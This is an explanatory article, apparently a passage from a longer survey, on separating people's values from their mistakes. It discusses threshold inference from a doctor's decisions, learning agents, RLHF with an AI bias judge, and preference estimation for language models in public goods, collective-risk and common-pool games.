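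Uncertain cases can also reveal a systematic error. Suppose the doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who uses every test result might see the doctor treat a patient with a 5% risk and send home one with a 40% risk, which no single threshold can explain. If the observer calculates each risk from blood pressure and heart rate alone, all the decisions fit one threshold. The observer can then learn how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against sending home a patient who needs it, and an assistant could apply the same weights using all the tests.

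The observer may not know which tests the doctor ignores. Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can still find the threshold, but the number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their proof also needs a technical condition, which roughly excludes coincidences where a doctor with a different threshold and different tests would make the same decisions.

In the Boltzmann model, an observer infers the strength of a preference from how often the person makes mistakes. Here the observer infers it from the risks the doctor accepts. This requires the doctor to be perfectly consistent, because after one careless decision there may be no threshold that fits the whole record. The observer who assumed perfect choice had the same problem after a single burger.

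The method assumes that the observer knows the true risk for each patient. Hospital records may provide good estimates for common conditions, but Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the assumption rarely holds in practice. The method also assumes that the doctor judges the risks correctly, given the tests they use. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and so treats when the risk seems to be at least 20%. If this doctor overestimates every risk by a factor of two, they will treat patients whose true risk is at least 10%, and the observer will infer that they consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad. The method can therefore distinguish a doctor's values from ignored evidence, but not from overestimated risks.

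### Mistakes that fade with experience

Someone new to a task makes mistakes that they later stop making. An observer who knows the person is learning can better explain their early choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what such an observer could learn under two assumptions.

The weaker assumption is that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then guess that the person's favourite option is whatever they chose last time. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and each choice is independent of the last, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the person loses, because every guess after the first repeats one of the person's own choices. When the commuter who has been taking route A discovers that route B is open again, the observer switches to B a day later. But an assistant that follows this rule only copies the person,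 so the guarantee gives no reason to expect it to correct a mistake before the person does.

The stronger assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, with a known β, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The observer can then calculate each reward from p(a), the share of all choices so far that went to option a:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all options)

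Subtracting the average fixes the zero point of the scale. Suppose a newcomer to the canteen values the salad 1 more than the burger and has β = 1, but doesn't know the food and picks at random for the first 20 lunches. After that they pick the salad 73% of the time. The formula gives an expected gap in value of about 0.78 after 100 lunches and 0.98 after 1,000, because the random choices become a smaller part of the record. If the newcomer's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The bound on this error is looser when people rarely choose some of the options.

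For sequences of decisions, the same method recovers the Q-values but not the rewards behind them, so potential shaping is still a problem. The paper also leaves open whether better guarantees exist for predicting the person's eventual choices.

All the results are theoretical, and they apply only to mistakes that people correct with experience. A customer who believes that the burger queue is slow, and so never joins it, will not find out that it is fast. An observer who expected the customer to learn would treat years of salad orders as strong evidence that the customer prefers salad.

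### An AI judge of which answers are biased

The most direct way to separate errors from values is to ask someone else which choices are errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do this with a language model in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way of training chatbots on comparisons between answers.

One of the biases they consider appears in a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. Their answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

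For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the person's chosen answer reflects a bias. The comparison then gets its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. With these settings, β is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6, so the formula works almost like a switch that turns off suspicious comparisons.

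Horter and colleagues used questions from a collection covering 29 biases. Each question had one correct answer and one biased answer. They simulated the human feedback, and in most tests they gave each question more biased labels than correct ones. They then trained a language model on this feedback and tested it on new questions. Before training, the model was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
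|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels to each correct one, other fixed values of β also gave about 2%. The Boltzmann rule predicts this, because changing β for every comparison only rescales the rewards, and the biased answer is still chosen in three comparisons out of four. The correct answer gets the higher reward only if β is more than three times as high for correct labels as for biased ones. At the settings above, a D of 0.35 for the correct label and 0.45 for the biased ones is enough. But if everyone had given the biased answer, a lower β would not have helped, because there would have been no evidence for the correct answer.

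The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where the judge was close to chance, accuracy rose by 1 point or less. In some cases the judge's judgements were consistently backwards, and Horter and colleagues corrected them using 20 labelled examples of each bias. They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers. In a smaller test, a judge that considered only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, and not which answer the person chose, gave no improvement.

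It is also unclear how much the simulated people contributed. The judge picked the less biased answer 82.2% of the time on a separate set of questions from the same collection. Following the judge and ignoring the feedback might therefore have worked better than the trained model, which achieved 67.6%.

The judge supplies the normative assumption that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Relying on it is fairly safe for the Linda puzzle, which has a provably correct answer. It is harder to defend when someone prefers a warm answer to a concise one, because the judge may call a preference a bias merely because it is unusual. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and argue that they override people only where long-running psychological research has shown that judgement is less rational. An AI judge is cheap and easy to obtain, but most questions about values have no known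 correct answer to check its verdicts against.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can test a joint model of errors and values more thoroughly on language models than on people. They can tell a language model what to value and put it in the same situation many times, using a new conversation each time so it has no record of its earlier choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this with Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*.

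Each model played three games with a partner that followed a rule disclosed in advance. The games lasted up to five rounds, and both players received 10 tokens per round:

- In the public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players combined.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them.
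- In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can run out.

The choices also affected an environmental score. Abels and colleagues describe what a player wants by the utility

U = (1/10) × [m((1 − a)X + aY) − e|X − Y| + gE]

where X is the player's own earnings, Y is the partner's and E is the environmental score. The weights m, e and g measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's earnings. A negative e means that the player likes inequality.

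Choices can't separate β from the scale of the weights, so Abels and colleagues require m, g and the size of e to add up to 1, and they measure utility in units of 10 tokens. Like any imposed scale, this treats everyone as caring equally overall. One of the 24 sets of instructions told the model to care about none of these things. Weights that add up to 1 can't all be zero, so they left this set out when they compared instructions with inferred values.

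They estimate these weights together with five numbers that describe how the player chooses: a discount factor, the chance of looking only one round ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, the chance of choosing completely at random, and β.

In the public goods game, observing a player in different situations can help separate the two sets of numbers. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, and only monetary payoffs matter to the player. In the last round, contributing is worthwhile only if a is above one third. In earlier rounds, if the partner copies the player's previous contribution, even a selfish player gains by giving up 0.4 now for 0.8 in the next round, provided their discount factor is above 0.5. A player who contributes until the last round and then stops is probably selfish and far-sighted, while one who contributes throughout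 probably cares about the partner.

Abels and colleagues used 500 situations per game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helps distinguish random choices from consistent ones. The inferred weights followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. The model of errors and values together predicted new choices better than three alternatives: a perfect planner with the instructed values, a model that kept the instructed values and fitted only the errors, and a model that fitted only the values and assumed almost perfect planning.

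The method was better at finding broad priorities than exact weights. The average estimated weight on money was 0.47 when the instructions implied one third and 0.48 when they implied one half. When the language models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game, or the lower estimate may reflect poor play rather than a different preference.

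The three language models also completed 15 tests of preferences, mostly simple choices about dividing tokens. Ten were established tests, and the researchers designed the other five. When given no instructions about what to value, the models appeared to care about a partner's earnings as much as their own in the tests, but almost only about their own in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because predictions based on the tests also underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

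Estimates from one game usually predicted the models' choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed values did. This is encouraging for an observer who doesn't have the instructions. But the instructions specified what the models should value and not what mistakes they should make, so the researchers had nothing similar to check the estimated errors against.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating players' errors and values together does not prove that they can be separated in only one way. The method also starts by assuming that players plan ahead and choose accurately unless the data suggest otherwise. This makes the method more likely to attribute a low contribution to selfishness when poor planning could also explain it.
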